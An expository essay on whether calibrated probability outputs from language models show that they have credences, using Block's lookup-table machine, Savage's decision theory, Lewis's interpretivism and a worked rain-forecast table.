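# Lookup-table arguments against inferring credences from a system's answers

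## Credence, calibration and the inference from one to the other

Lookup-table arguments are thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Each describes a machine that behaves like a thinker only because somebody has stored the right reply to every input in advance, and each is meant to show that behaviour alone does not make a mind. In the best known, from 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by searching an enormous list of possible conversations. Block was arguing about intelligence, but the same reasoning may apply to degrees of belief. People now ask computer systems, especially language models, how likely a claim is to be true, and the systems often give good estimates. Some researchers conclude that such a system must be more confident of some claims than of others, but a lookup table might give equally good estimates without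 being confident of anything.

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. A proposition is what a sentence claims, and it can be true or false. A credence takes a value between 0 and 1 and is a state of whoever holds it. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident of rain, whether or not anybody asks. A probability that a system prints on a screen is an output, not a state of confidence. An output may express a credence, as when a forecaster says "70%" because that is how confident she is. But a number can also appear with no confidence behind it, as when someone throws a die with "70%" painted on every face.

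Calibration is a property of a forecaster's outputs. She is calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability. For example, if a quiz player gives 70% to each of ten claims about capital cities and seven are true, those answers are calibrated.

| Claim | Probability given | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 80% | yes |
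| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 80% | yes |
| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | 80% | yes |
| Wellington is the capital of New Zealand | 80% | yes |
| Casablanca is the capital of Morocco | 80% | no |
| Zurich is the capital of Switzerland | 20% | no |
| Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil | 20% | no |
| Karachi is the capital of Pakistan | 20% | no |
| Lagos is the capital of Nigeria | 20% | no |
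| Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania | 20% | yes |

Four of the five claims at 80% are true, and one of the five at 20%, so the player is calibrated on this quiz. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, computes it by sorting predictions into ten bins of equal size, finding the gap in each bin between the probability given and the share that came true, and averaging the gaps. With two bins, the quiz player's error is 0. If she had said 95% and 5% instead, each gap would be 15 percentage points and the error 0.15. The error doesn't measure resolution, which is how far the probabilities separate true claims from false ones, so answering 50% on all ten would also have given an error of 0.

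Ten claims are very little evidence of calibration. Even a player whose 80% claims are true exactly 80% of the time in the long run would get exactly four out of five right only about 41% of the time. Measuring calibration takes a long record, which a language model can produce in an afternoon.

### How a language model gives a probability

A language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers tune on huge quantities of text until it predicts the next token well. The network turns the text into arrays of numbers, passes them through many layers and ends with a score for each token in its vocabulary. It then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total,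 which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, but a credence is about a proposition. An experimenter can connect the two by wording a question so that the next token is a verdict on the proposition. Kadavath and colleagues give the model a question (who was the first president of the United States?), a proposed answer (George Washington) and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and end the prompt just before the letter of the chosen option. They take the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option as its probability that the proposed answer is right, and call it P(True). They first tested this on multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks, pairing each question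 once with its correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong answer. Their largest model was well calibrated except near the two ends of the scale, where it was overconfident.

The researcher can also ask the model for a percentage. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of asking a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. If the model writes "75%", the researcher takes its credence to be 0.75. The model samples this number from possible tokens, as it does any other text, so a second try may give a different one. A third method is to ask who directed the film many times and count the answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 runs out of 100, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%.

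### The inference

Kadavath and colleagues go from the numbers to a state behind them almost in passing. A model that gives calibrated answers when someone asks whether it knows a thing, they write, "must know something about what it knows". Of the True/False format they say that, if the model does better than chance and especially if it is calibrated, P(True) "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

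1. The system's probabilities are calibrated.
2. If the system had credences, that would explain why its probabilities are calibrated.
3. So the system has credences.

The quiz player's case shows why premise 2 is appealing. She has read atlases and watched the news, and her confidence in each claim has followed that evidence. Evidence tends to point toward the truth, and she says the number that fits her confidence. Each of these facts helps explain why the claims she puts at 80% are mostly true.

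The conclusion still does not follow from the two premises by logic alone, because something else might explain the calibration, just as a burst pipe rather than rain might explain a wet street. The argument needs the further premise that nothing else explains the calibration equally well, which makes it an inference to the best explanation. Keeling and Street examine an argument of the same form that starts from abilities such as spatial reasoning. They compare it to a well-known defence of science, on which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the unobservable things they describe did not exist. They judge the evidence for credences in language models "inconclusive". They also quote a rival explanation, unrelated to lookup tables, that a model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person.

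A lookup table offers another rival explanation. It pairs each input with a stored output and retrieves that output without computing it, as a printed tide table gives the height of the water for a date and an hour. A card with the quiz player's ten answers copied on to it is a lookup table with ten rows. Its calibration error on the quiz is 0, the same as hers, but nobody thinks the card has a credence about Canberra.

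How much the card weakens the argument depends on what premise 1 covers. It may cover only a weak profile, meaning a system's scores on some set of test questions, which is all that any experiment provides. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes performance on a task as at best defeasible evidence of the underlying ability. The card is an extreme illustration, since anyone with a pen can make one that matches the player's whole score. It is just as easy to tell the two apart by asking whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The player, who gave 80% to Canberra, should give Sydney no more than 20%, while the card has no entry for Sydney.

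A system's strong profile is the set of answers it would give to every possible input, including rewordings, follow-ups and questions that nobody will ever ask. It contains no information about how the system arrives at those answers. To match a strong profile, a table needs a separate entry for every possible input. Keeling and Street describe a language model as a mathematical function from sequences of tokens to probabilities for the next token, and the neural network as the thing that realises the function. A table with one row for each sequence would realise the same function by other means.

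When an exhaustive table matches a strong profile, asking another question can't expose it, because the table already holds the answer. If such a table has no credences, then no set of answers, however large, guarantees that the system giving them has any. This is a much stronger result than the card can support, but it concerns what is possible, while the inference above concerns what is likely. Muddy footprints in a garden are still good evidence that someone crossed it, even though a helicopter could in principle have lowered a pair of boots to make them. The card is an ordinary object that matches the system's answers poorly, whereas the exhaustive table matches them well but is a very strange machine. Anyone who uses the table against the further premise, that nothing else explains the calibration as well, therefore has to say why it is a serious rival explanation for the system at hand.

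### Three views of what a credence is

Whether a table could share the profile and lack the credences depends on what credences are, and philosophers and economists have given different answers.

On the mentalist view, credences are real internal states that help to cause behaviour. Together with desires, they explain why an agent acts as it does, as beliefs do in everyday explanations, except that credences come in degrees. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models use the word in this sense. Those researchers hope to learn about a model's processing from its confidence, and they could not do so from a number with no causal role inside the model.

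On the behaviourist view, credences are numbers derived from a pattern of choices, with no claim about inner states. The classic source is *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), by the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage considers asking a person which of two events he thinks more probable, but rejects this method on the grounds that a state of mind that shows itself only in talk has no bearing on how people decide. He proposes watching a choice instead. A man is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white, and an experimenter offers him a dollar if he names one that proves to be good. If he names the brown egg, then it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good. Savage also proves that when a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain conditions (for example, that whoever prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*), exactly one assignment of probabilities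 represents the person as choosing whatever has the highest expected value for him.

On this behaviourist view, a column of percentages is the wrong kind of evidence for credences unless the system also acts on them. A machine that chooses in the right pattern across all possible cases has credences, whatever is inside it, so an exhaustive table of choices would have them too. Not everyone reads Savage's theorem this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's conditions and yet have little to do with its actual beliefs, which makes sense only if beliefs are something over and above preferences.

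On the interpretivist view, a system has a credence when the best interpretation of all its behaviour assigns it that credence. An interpretation is better the more closely it fits the system's beliefs to its evidence and its actions to its beliefs and desires. Much of this discussion starts from *Radical Interpretation* (1974), in which David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing yet about his mind, and asks how the physical facts determine what he believes and to what degree. Two of Lewis's principles are especially important. Under the principle of charity, we should credit Karl with the beliefs he ought to have, given his history of evidence and training. Under the principle of rationalization, those beliefs and his desires must give him good reasons for what he does.

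Applied to behaviour alone, this view treats an exhaustive table much as behaviourism does, so the table has a credence of 0.8 if the best interpretation of its answers assigns it one. Lewis would probably not agree. The physical facts about Karl include facts about his parts and about what causes what inside him, so two Karls who behaved alike in every possible situation could still differ in what they believe. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) illustrates the role of inner states with a pocket calculator, in which a hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in the workings of calculators of that model. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* includes interpretivism among the subjects of myths about Lewis. On Elliott's reading, Lewis took belief states to be nodes in a causal network, which we label with contents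 much as we label temperatures with numbers.

The lookup-table argument is therefore aimed most naturally at someone who shares the mentalist's idea of a credence and thinks that the right answers are enough to establish one. A table refutes this view only if it matches the profile while plainly lacking credences. If the opponent can reply that the table does have credences, only stored in an unusual way, the example fails. The ten-row card is safe from that reply, but it matches hardly any of the profile. An exhaustive table does match it, but it is much less obvious that a machine lacks credences if it never gives a wrong-looking answer to any question.

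## Block's conversation machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the judge often gets it wrong. Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle win without thinking. It could store a response to every possible input, so that it "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". They spent only a few lines on the idea. Jack Copeland, who quotes them in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, observes that several philosophers have since rediscovered the objection and that Ned Block usually gets the credit.

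Block did much more with the idea than earlier writers had. He spends the first third of *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) strengthening the view he means to refute, so that nobody can accuse him of attacking a weak version.

### The view under attack

The view is a form of behaviourism. It holds that being intelligent means behaving, or being able to behave, in a certain way, whatever goes on inside. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test, which makes the test infallible. Nobody could then say that a machine had passed by luck, or that an intelligent one had failed for some irrelevant reason. If intelligence is instead a disposition to pass, a single lucky or unlucky session doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent.

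The judge is still a weak point. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that in one version imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. "Father" ranks above "everybody" on its list, so anyone who types "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock question about fathers. The program needs only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are, so Block drops the judge. He also grants, though he doubts it, that behaviourists can define in their own terms what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

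Most philosophers had by then given up behaviourism about states such as pain and desire, largely because of three objections. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that a desire leads to no particular behaviour by itself. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will not reach for one if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain and never show it, or who show it convincingly and feel none. The third objection is that a paralysed person can be in pain without any tendency to wince or cry out.

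Block finds that all three objections, when applied to intelligence, can show that an intelligent being might not behave intelligently. For example, a machine might play dumb because it believes that acting clever is against its interests. But none of them shows that an unintelligent being could behave intelligently in every situation. Although an actor can fake a pain he does not feel, faking intelligence perfectly, in answer to any question, would seem to take intelligence. So the behaviourist can still hold that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence.

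To deal with the machine that plays dumb, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition is roughly a long list of conditionals of the form "if this input comes, that output follows". A capacity adds internal conditions to the if-clauses, such as working hands and a wish to answer, so people who are paralysed or playing dumb keep the capacity even when they cannot or will not use it. The behaviourist may describe these internal conditions in physiological terms, without mentioning wishes or beliefs. On the resulting view, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This makes intelligence almost entirely a matter of a system's strong profile.

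### How the machine works

Block now needs something that has this capacity but plainly has no intelligence. A typist can type only so many characters in an hour, on a keyboard with only so many keys, so the number of different strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. He imagines a large and clever team going through all these strings and keeping only those that read as a conversation between a judge, who may type gibberish, and a second party whose replies make sense. The team records these strings on tape.

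The machine searches the tape for strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Suppose the judge types "Have you ever been to Norwich?" The machine finds the strings that begin with this question. Some continue with "No, why?" and others with "Once, for a wedding." The machine happens to pick one of the latter and types its second sentence. The judge asks whose wedding it was. The machine finds the strings that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types "My sister's, and it rained all day." The judge remarks that the photographs must have come out badly, and the machine replies "She's under an umbrella in every one," which it finds by the same search.

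The machine keeps no record of the wedding or the weather, though its third reply makes it look as if it remembers the rain. That reply fits the second only because the team threw out every string in which the two contradicted each other, such as one in which the bride squints into the sun.

The second version of the machine stores conversations as a tree. The programmers write down every possible opening remark and put just one sensible reply under each. Below each reply they write every remark the judge could make next, again with one reply under each, and so on until the hour runs out. The work is easier if they imagine a specific person in a specific situation. Block suggests an aunt whose nephew has brought her into the room to answer silly questions. He calls her Aunt Bertha in 1981 and Aunt Bubbles in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995). If the judge asks Aunt Bubbles to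 explain general relativity, the stored reply might be that he should ask her nephew, who is the professor. If he then types a row of x's and y's, the stored reply might be that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

A conversation is a path down this tree, and the machine's only record of what has been said is its position on that path. Strings that begin the same way share a branch, which avoids a huge amount of duplication. The tree version also always gives the same reply in the same conversation, while the string-searching version may not. Block considers neither version more intelligent than the other.

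The argument also extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and produce pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. Having such eyes would be no reason to call a Martian unintelligent. Programmers could therefore in principle list what a body should do after every possible sequence of sensations, and a robot that followed the list would act in every situation as an intelligent person would.

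### What follows from it

The argument against the neo-Turing Test conception is short:

1. If the conception is true, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the conception is false.

Premise 2 holds by construction. For premise 3 Block relies mainly on the description of the machine, which he says "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when someone intelligent is at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, so the radio has no capacity of its own to answer them. The machine's programmers finished their work before the judge sat down, and no signal from him ever reaches them. The machine, unlike the radio, is therefore a counterexample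 to the conception.

Block draws a further conclusion, which he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. More exactly, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. This goes beyond step 4, since a machine could make good sense for an hour and still not talk like any actual person. Block admits this gap and closes it by supposing that the programmers use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to make the machine say exactly what she would say. In 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reported that many classes in the philosophy of artificial intelligence began from psychologism.

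Psychologism can sound like prejudice against anything that works differently from a human being. Michael Dummett held that we could credit a Martian or a robot that used language as we do with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block partly agrees. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds run on very different principles, as if another team of engineers had made a different choice at every point in the design. Block writes that it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians are not intelligent.

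Block can accept that the Martians are intelligent while denying that the machine is. Psychologism is only the claim that at least one kind of processing, searching a store of ready-made replies, cannot produce intelligent behaviour, so it allows intelligent behaviour to come from different kinds of processing. Block even doubts that unintelligent systems with perfect behaviour have any interesting kind of processing in common, because he can imagine other such systems, including a machine that computes a person's replies from a theory of her psychology. So if a similar argument works for credences, it will rule out one way of producing probabilities without showing which ways are good enough.

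The machine also need only be possible in a weak sense. Block concedes that the list of strings may be too big for any real machine to hold, but replies that his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence were just the ability to pass the test, an unintelligent system that passes would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with very different physics, a comparison he makes in 1995. One conceivable exception is therefore enough to refute the claim. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, defends the test for practical purposes but grants that Block is right in principle.

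Copeland answers that Turing was not defining thinking as success in the game, since he allowed that a machine might think and yet fail because it thought so differently from a person. Copeland reads him as claiming only that whatever plays the game well does in fact think, which can be true in our world even if it is false in a world with room for the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly takes Turing to say that conversation gives good grounds for supposing intelligence. Copeland is probably right about Turing. Block's argument refutes the view that intelligence consists in the right behaviour, but the inference from calibration to credences uses behaviour only as evidence.

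### Block's replies to objections

In much of the 1981 paper, Block answers objections. One is that the argument proves too much, since the intelligence of any intelligent machine could be credited to its programmers. Block denies that he relies on any such principle. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, the intelligence it shows will be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though it is largely the work of our parents. His machine is different because every clever thing it types, such as a good pun, is something a particular programmer already thought of for exactly that point in the conversation.

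Another objector accuses Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent". We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, so adding a condition about what happens inside them gives the word a new use. Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, from either two draws or a win and a loss. Spectators may take him for a genius until they find out how he does it, but they don't redefine intelligence when they change their minds. Block argues that the ordinary concept has always allowed for performances that mislead us about the performer's intelligence. Shieber mentions a similar trick, in which a system too weak to pass a Turing test could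 pass one by acting as the judge in another at the same time and passing the messages on.

The example does show that the ordinary concept depends partly on how a performance comes about. But Jones is more like the radio than the machine, because he can't play well unless the grandmasters are present and thinking. His case shows that we withdraw praise when we learn that someone is relaying another person's moves. It takes a further step to say the same about a device that already contains all its moves. Block's example of a man with a photographic memory is closer to the machine. The man could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of brilliant philosophers gave him the strings to memorize.

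Block is not sure what he would say if human beings turned out to process information just as the machine does. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, in which case he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He doesn't think this weakens his argument now. An atheist likewise has to grant that if he were God, God would exist, but he can do so without giving up atheism. Block adds that there is no serious doubt that humans don't work like the machine, since it is absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded both Block's arguments and the reader's responses to them and put the recordings in the reader's brain.

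One objection is that a machine whose strings date from last year cannot discuss this week's news. Block answers that being out of date does not make a machine unintelligent, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

The last objections concern the length of the test. The machine's strings last an hour, so a test of unpredictable length would expose it. Block replies that the programmers could make strings long enough for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too. Few could keep up a test for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred. The objector may answer that people stop for irrelevant reasons, such as boredom, full memories and death, and that without these a person could go on for ever, while each machine's strings must end. Block accepts this difference, but says that stating it requires separating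 the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and that a behaviourist who does so has already given up the view that only behaviour matters.

Block is less convincing when he tries to remove the difference. He suggests that if human memory could hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might replace the strings with loops that repeat after a thousand years, and no human would notice. He also imagines programmers who keep adding to the strings while the machine runs, without seeing what the judge types. These versions are odder than the original machine, and the argument does not depend on them.

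### Mere echoes and cosmic accidents

After the chess story, Block writes that his machine's performances "are all echoes" and so give no reason to credit it with intelligence. He explains in a footnote that by echoes he means that the machine's information processing is of the most elementary kind, and that this makes it unintelligent, regardless of where its replies came from. If the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without anyone compiling the strings, he argues that it would be just as unintelligent, although it would have no programmers to echo.

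The footnote separates two ideas that the main text combines. Copying explains why a performance may be misleading evidence, since the intelligence behind it may belong to someone else, while the way the machine processes inputs explains why it has no intelligence of its own. The accidental machine has the same mechanism as the original, so on Block's view it also lacks intelligence, even though no intelligence went into making it. By the same reasoning, to settle whether a table of probabilities has credences, one would have to look at what it does with an input, not at who filled it in or whether anybody did.

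This also removes some of the support for premise 3, because in the accidental case there are no programmers whose intelligence the machine could be displaying. The only reason left is the simplicity of the mechanism, and Block can't say exactly how much complexity would be enough. He writes that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more about it. He argues that he doesn't have to, just as anyone could refute a definition of life by pointing out that it implies paper clips are alive, without offering a better definition.

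The comparison is logically fair, but we are more certain about paper clips. Nobody has ever had reason to think a paper clip is alive, whereas the machine gives every outward sign of intelligence, and we discount those signs only because we know how it works. Block offers little further argument to anyone who is not persuaded by that knowledge.

### Is it the processing or the behaviour?

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that it is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes, and concludes that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

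If Ben-Yami is right, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker in some respect. The transcript of an hour's conversation won't reveal the difference, because every reply in it is sensible. One difference is that the machine runs out of strings at the end of the hour, when a person would carry on. But this doesn't seem to be why the machine is unintelligent, since a machine with strings lasting a century seems no cleverer. Another difference is in the connection between words and things. A speaker who says that it is raining can usually look out of the window, while the typing machine answers the same way whatever the weather. This is a more plausible explanation, because much of what we count as understanding a word shows in how someone uses it when the thing is present. But Block's robot has this connection too, because its list pairs rainy sensations with remarks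 about rain.

A defender of Ben-Yami's position might answer that the robot says nothing of its own and only plays back lines, as a parrot or a tape recorder does. Whether this is a point about behaviour depends on what "behaviour" means. Block noted in 1995 that ordinary descriptions of behaviour are full of psychological assumptions. For example, the same movements might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they have another. If behaviour means sounds and movements, actual and possible, then the robot's behaviour can be exactly like a person's, so it cannot be what makes the robot unintelligent. If behaviour includes the difference between making a remark and playing one back, then the robot's does differ from a person's, but only because of how the robot produces its sounds, and a defender who says this has conceded most of what Block wanted to show.

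Ben-Yami's objection concedes Block's whole point only if it appeals to how the machine produces its answers internally. Whether a machine is playing back somebody's lines depends partly on who first spoke or wrote them, and a behaviourist could count that history as part of behaviour while still ignoring what happens inside the machine. The accidental machine tests this proposal because nobody wrote its lines. Anyone who still finds it unintelligent has to explain why by its mechanism, as Block does. The objection therefore fails for readers who share Block's verdict on the accidental machine, but may succeed for those who do not.

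One can also reject premise 3 outright. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that cognitive properties are a kind of input-output property, so how a brain is wired between its input and output surfaces makes no difference to what its owner thinks. His test case is a version of Blockhead, a name Block traces to a 1993 paper by Frank Jackson. A computer replaces your brain and controls your body by radio, using an enormous set of spreadsheets. It finds the current state of your senses in the first column of the open sheet, then reads from the second what your muscles should do and from the third which sheet to open next. On the kind of view Pelczar defends, a system with the same input-output properties as your brain shares your beliefs, so if you believe that voles are mammals, the system does too.

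## A table that answers with probabilities

Pelczar's spreadsheets hold instructions for a whole body, and nobody could write them out. A table of probabilities on a narrow subject is far easier to make and can fit on a page.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know each morning whether it will rain that day. She relies on three signs: falling air pressure, dark cloud in the west and a south wind. For each sign, she may have seen it, seen that it is absent, or not looked, so her evidence can take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 forms. Where she lives, it rains on 30% of days. Pressure falls on the morning of 80% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. For dark cloud the figures are 70% and 20%, and for a south wind 60% and 30%. Suppose also that among rainy days, knowing about one sign doesn't help her guess another, and that the same is true among dry days.

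Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. Before she looks at anything, the odds of rain are 3 to 7. Each sign she sees multiplies the odds by the number of times commoner it is before rain than before dry weather: 2 for falling pressure, 3.5 for dark cloud and 2 for a south wind. If she sees all three, the odds are 3/7 × 2 × 3.5 × 2 = 6, or six to one, which is a probability of 6/7, about 0.86. A missing sign counts too. Pressure holds steady on 20% of rainy days and 60% of dry ones, so steady pressure divides the odds by three. Here are eight of the 27 rows:

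| Falling pressure | Dark cloud in the west | South wind | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| not observed | not observed | not observed | 0.30 |
| present | not observed | not observed | 0.46 |
| present | absent | not observed | 0.24 |
| present | present | not observed | 0.75 |
| not observed | present | present | 0.75 |
| present | present | absent | 0.63 |
| present | present | present | 0.86 |
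| absent | absent | absent | 0.03 |

Now suppose she works out all 27 numbers and has someone build a machine that stores them in a table. It has a display and three switches, one per sign, each with three positions. The machine finds the row that matches the switches and displays its number. It never multiplies anything, although a device that stored only the seven percentages could calculate the same 27 answers.

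The machine is calibrated. Over 10,000 days on which the forecaster checks all three signs, she will find all three on about 1,176 days, and it will rain on about 1,008 of those, or six in seven. She will find none on about 2,424 days, and it will rain on about 72 of those, or 3%. The other rows are calibrated too, as long as the percentages hold for the local weather and her reasons for not checking a sign are unrelated to the weather. If she looked west only when her knee ached, for example, and it ached before rain, some rows would be wrong. The machine also has some resolution, unlike a display stuck at 0.30.

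The machine seems to learn from evidence as the morning goes on. Setting the pressure switch to "present" raises the display from 0.30 to 0.46, and adding dark cloud raises it to 0.75. A south wind then raises it to 0.86, while the lack of one lowers it to 0.63. The order of the observations doesn't affect the final number.

The numbers are also consistent in a less obvious way. On mornings with falling pressure and dark cloud, the wind is from the south 52.5% of the time. The average of the two possible next forecasts, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.525 × 0.86 + 0.475 × 0.63 ≈ 0.75, the forecast already on the display. A person whose forecasts lacked this property could predict which way she was about to change her mind, and she would do better to change it at once. The machine never compares one row with another, and the rows agree because the forecaster calculated them correctly.

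With twenty signs instead of three, the table has 3^20 rows, about 3.5 billion. At one byte per row, it would still fit on a phone.

### From intelligence to credence

Block's argument can be restated for this machine. The machine can give the right probability for rain, at least on evidence of these kinds, but it has no credences. So having credences about rain must involve more than the capacity to give the right probability on any evidence.

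The arithmetic supports the claim about capacity, but the claim that the machine has no credences needs a separate argument. It does not follow from Block's verdict that his conversation machine is as stupid as a toaster. Block thinks it plausible that intelligence is a second-order property, which a system has when its beliefs, desires and other such states change in certain ways in response to the senses and to one another. Credences are among those first-order states. A system might have a few beliefs and still be unintelligent because they do not interact in the right ways. Someone could therefore accept Block's verdict and still wonder whether the conversation machine believes anything.

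The case against behaviourism about credence may not need the table. Block thought the older objections to behaviourist accounts of belief, about ice cream cones, perfect actors and paralysed people, were already decisive. They apply to credence with little adjustment. A bookmaker who thinks rain 75% likely may quote 60% to bring in customers. A weather presenter who dreads complaints about ruined picnics may announce 90%. The number someone gives depends on what she wants as well as on how confident she is, so her confidence can't consist in the number she gives.

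But the bookmaker does have a credence about rain. The older cases replace one set of mental states with another that leads to the same behaviour, so they show that a person's answers leave open which credences she has, but not that a system could give all the right answers and have none. It is hard to see how a mere pretender could do that. If a liar's invented probabilities turn out to be calibrated whatever evidence she is given, she must be getting good numbers from somewhere, most likely from her own opinion about the weather. Block noticed the same difficulty about faking intelligence and used his machine to avoid it. If the rain machine has no credences, it avoids the difficulty about credence, because it is not pretending. It is also the kind of example needed against the argument from calibration, which concludes that a system has credences at all, whatever their values.

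So far the machine only displays numbers, but credences are also supposed to guide action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. A defender of the inference from calibration might say that the rain machine is too poor an example to prove anything, because it doesn't act on its forecasts.

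Actions are easy to add to the table. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain should be glad to pay 70 cents for it and should refuse to pay 80. The forecaster adds a column for each price from 1 cent to 99 cents and writes "buy" or "decline" in each space, which takes 27 × 99 = 2,673 entries. She adds another column for whether to take an umbrella. If getting soaked is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella all day, taking one is worthwhile whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. The entry is "take it" when she has observed nothing (0.30) and "leave it" when the pressure is falling but the western sky is clear (0.24). A robot arm carries out the actions listed in the row.

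She can now remove the column of probabilities, and the robot arm keeps buying tickets and picking up umbrellas as before. The machine no longer contains any probabilities, but anyone who watched it trade could work out each forecast to within about a cent.

### If credences are patterns of choice

The behaviourist can't deny that this machine has credences, provided that its choices fit together in the right way. In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Taking the umbrella, for example, leads to a dry but encumbered day if it rains and a needlessly encumbered day if it doesn't. Apart from the condition that preferences form a consistent order, Savage's best-known requirement is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, a preference between them should depend only on the states where they differ. The forecaster can check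 her entries against such conditions and correct any that break them. One condition requires preferences among gambles that divide the possibilities as finely as you like, such as bets on longer and longer runs of coin tosses, so a finite table can only come close to meeting them all. The closer it comes, the more nearly Savage's theorem fixes one set of probabilities for the machine, in which the probability of rain given falling pressure and dark cloud is 0.75.

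A behaviourist may be content with this. An economist who wants to predict what the robot arm will pay for a ticket needs the 0.75 but not a theory of what produces it. On this view, "the machine's credence is 0.75" is only a compact description of the table's 99 entries.

That description doesn't establish that the system has credences in the ordinary sense. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that describing a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires doesn't make it one. "Representation is one thing, reality is another," they write. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain course of action will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still chooses what keeps her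 safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still gives him the credences he had before the blow.

Such a Holmes may be impossible. Perhaps preferences are so closely tied to credences and desires that a person couldn't lose their credences and desires and keep their preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption, which the theorem doesn't supply, and that it needs a defense, either as a fact about psychology or as a definition.

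The theory describes people's actual psychology badly. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but will not make the same trip to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though they save ten dollars either way. In experiments on preference reversal, people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, which suggests that their preferences have no consistent order. A behaviourist could reply that people fit the theory approximately, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that rival theories of choice fit people better, such as prospect theory, which psychologists developed to account for this kind of behaviour.

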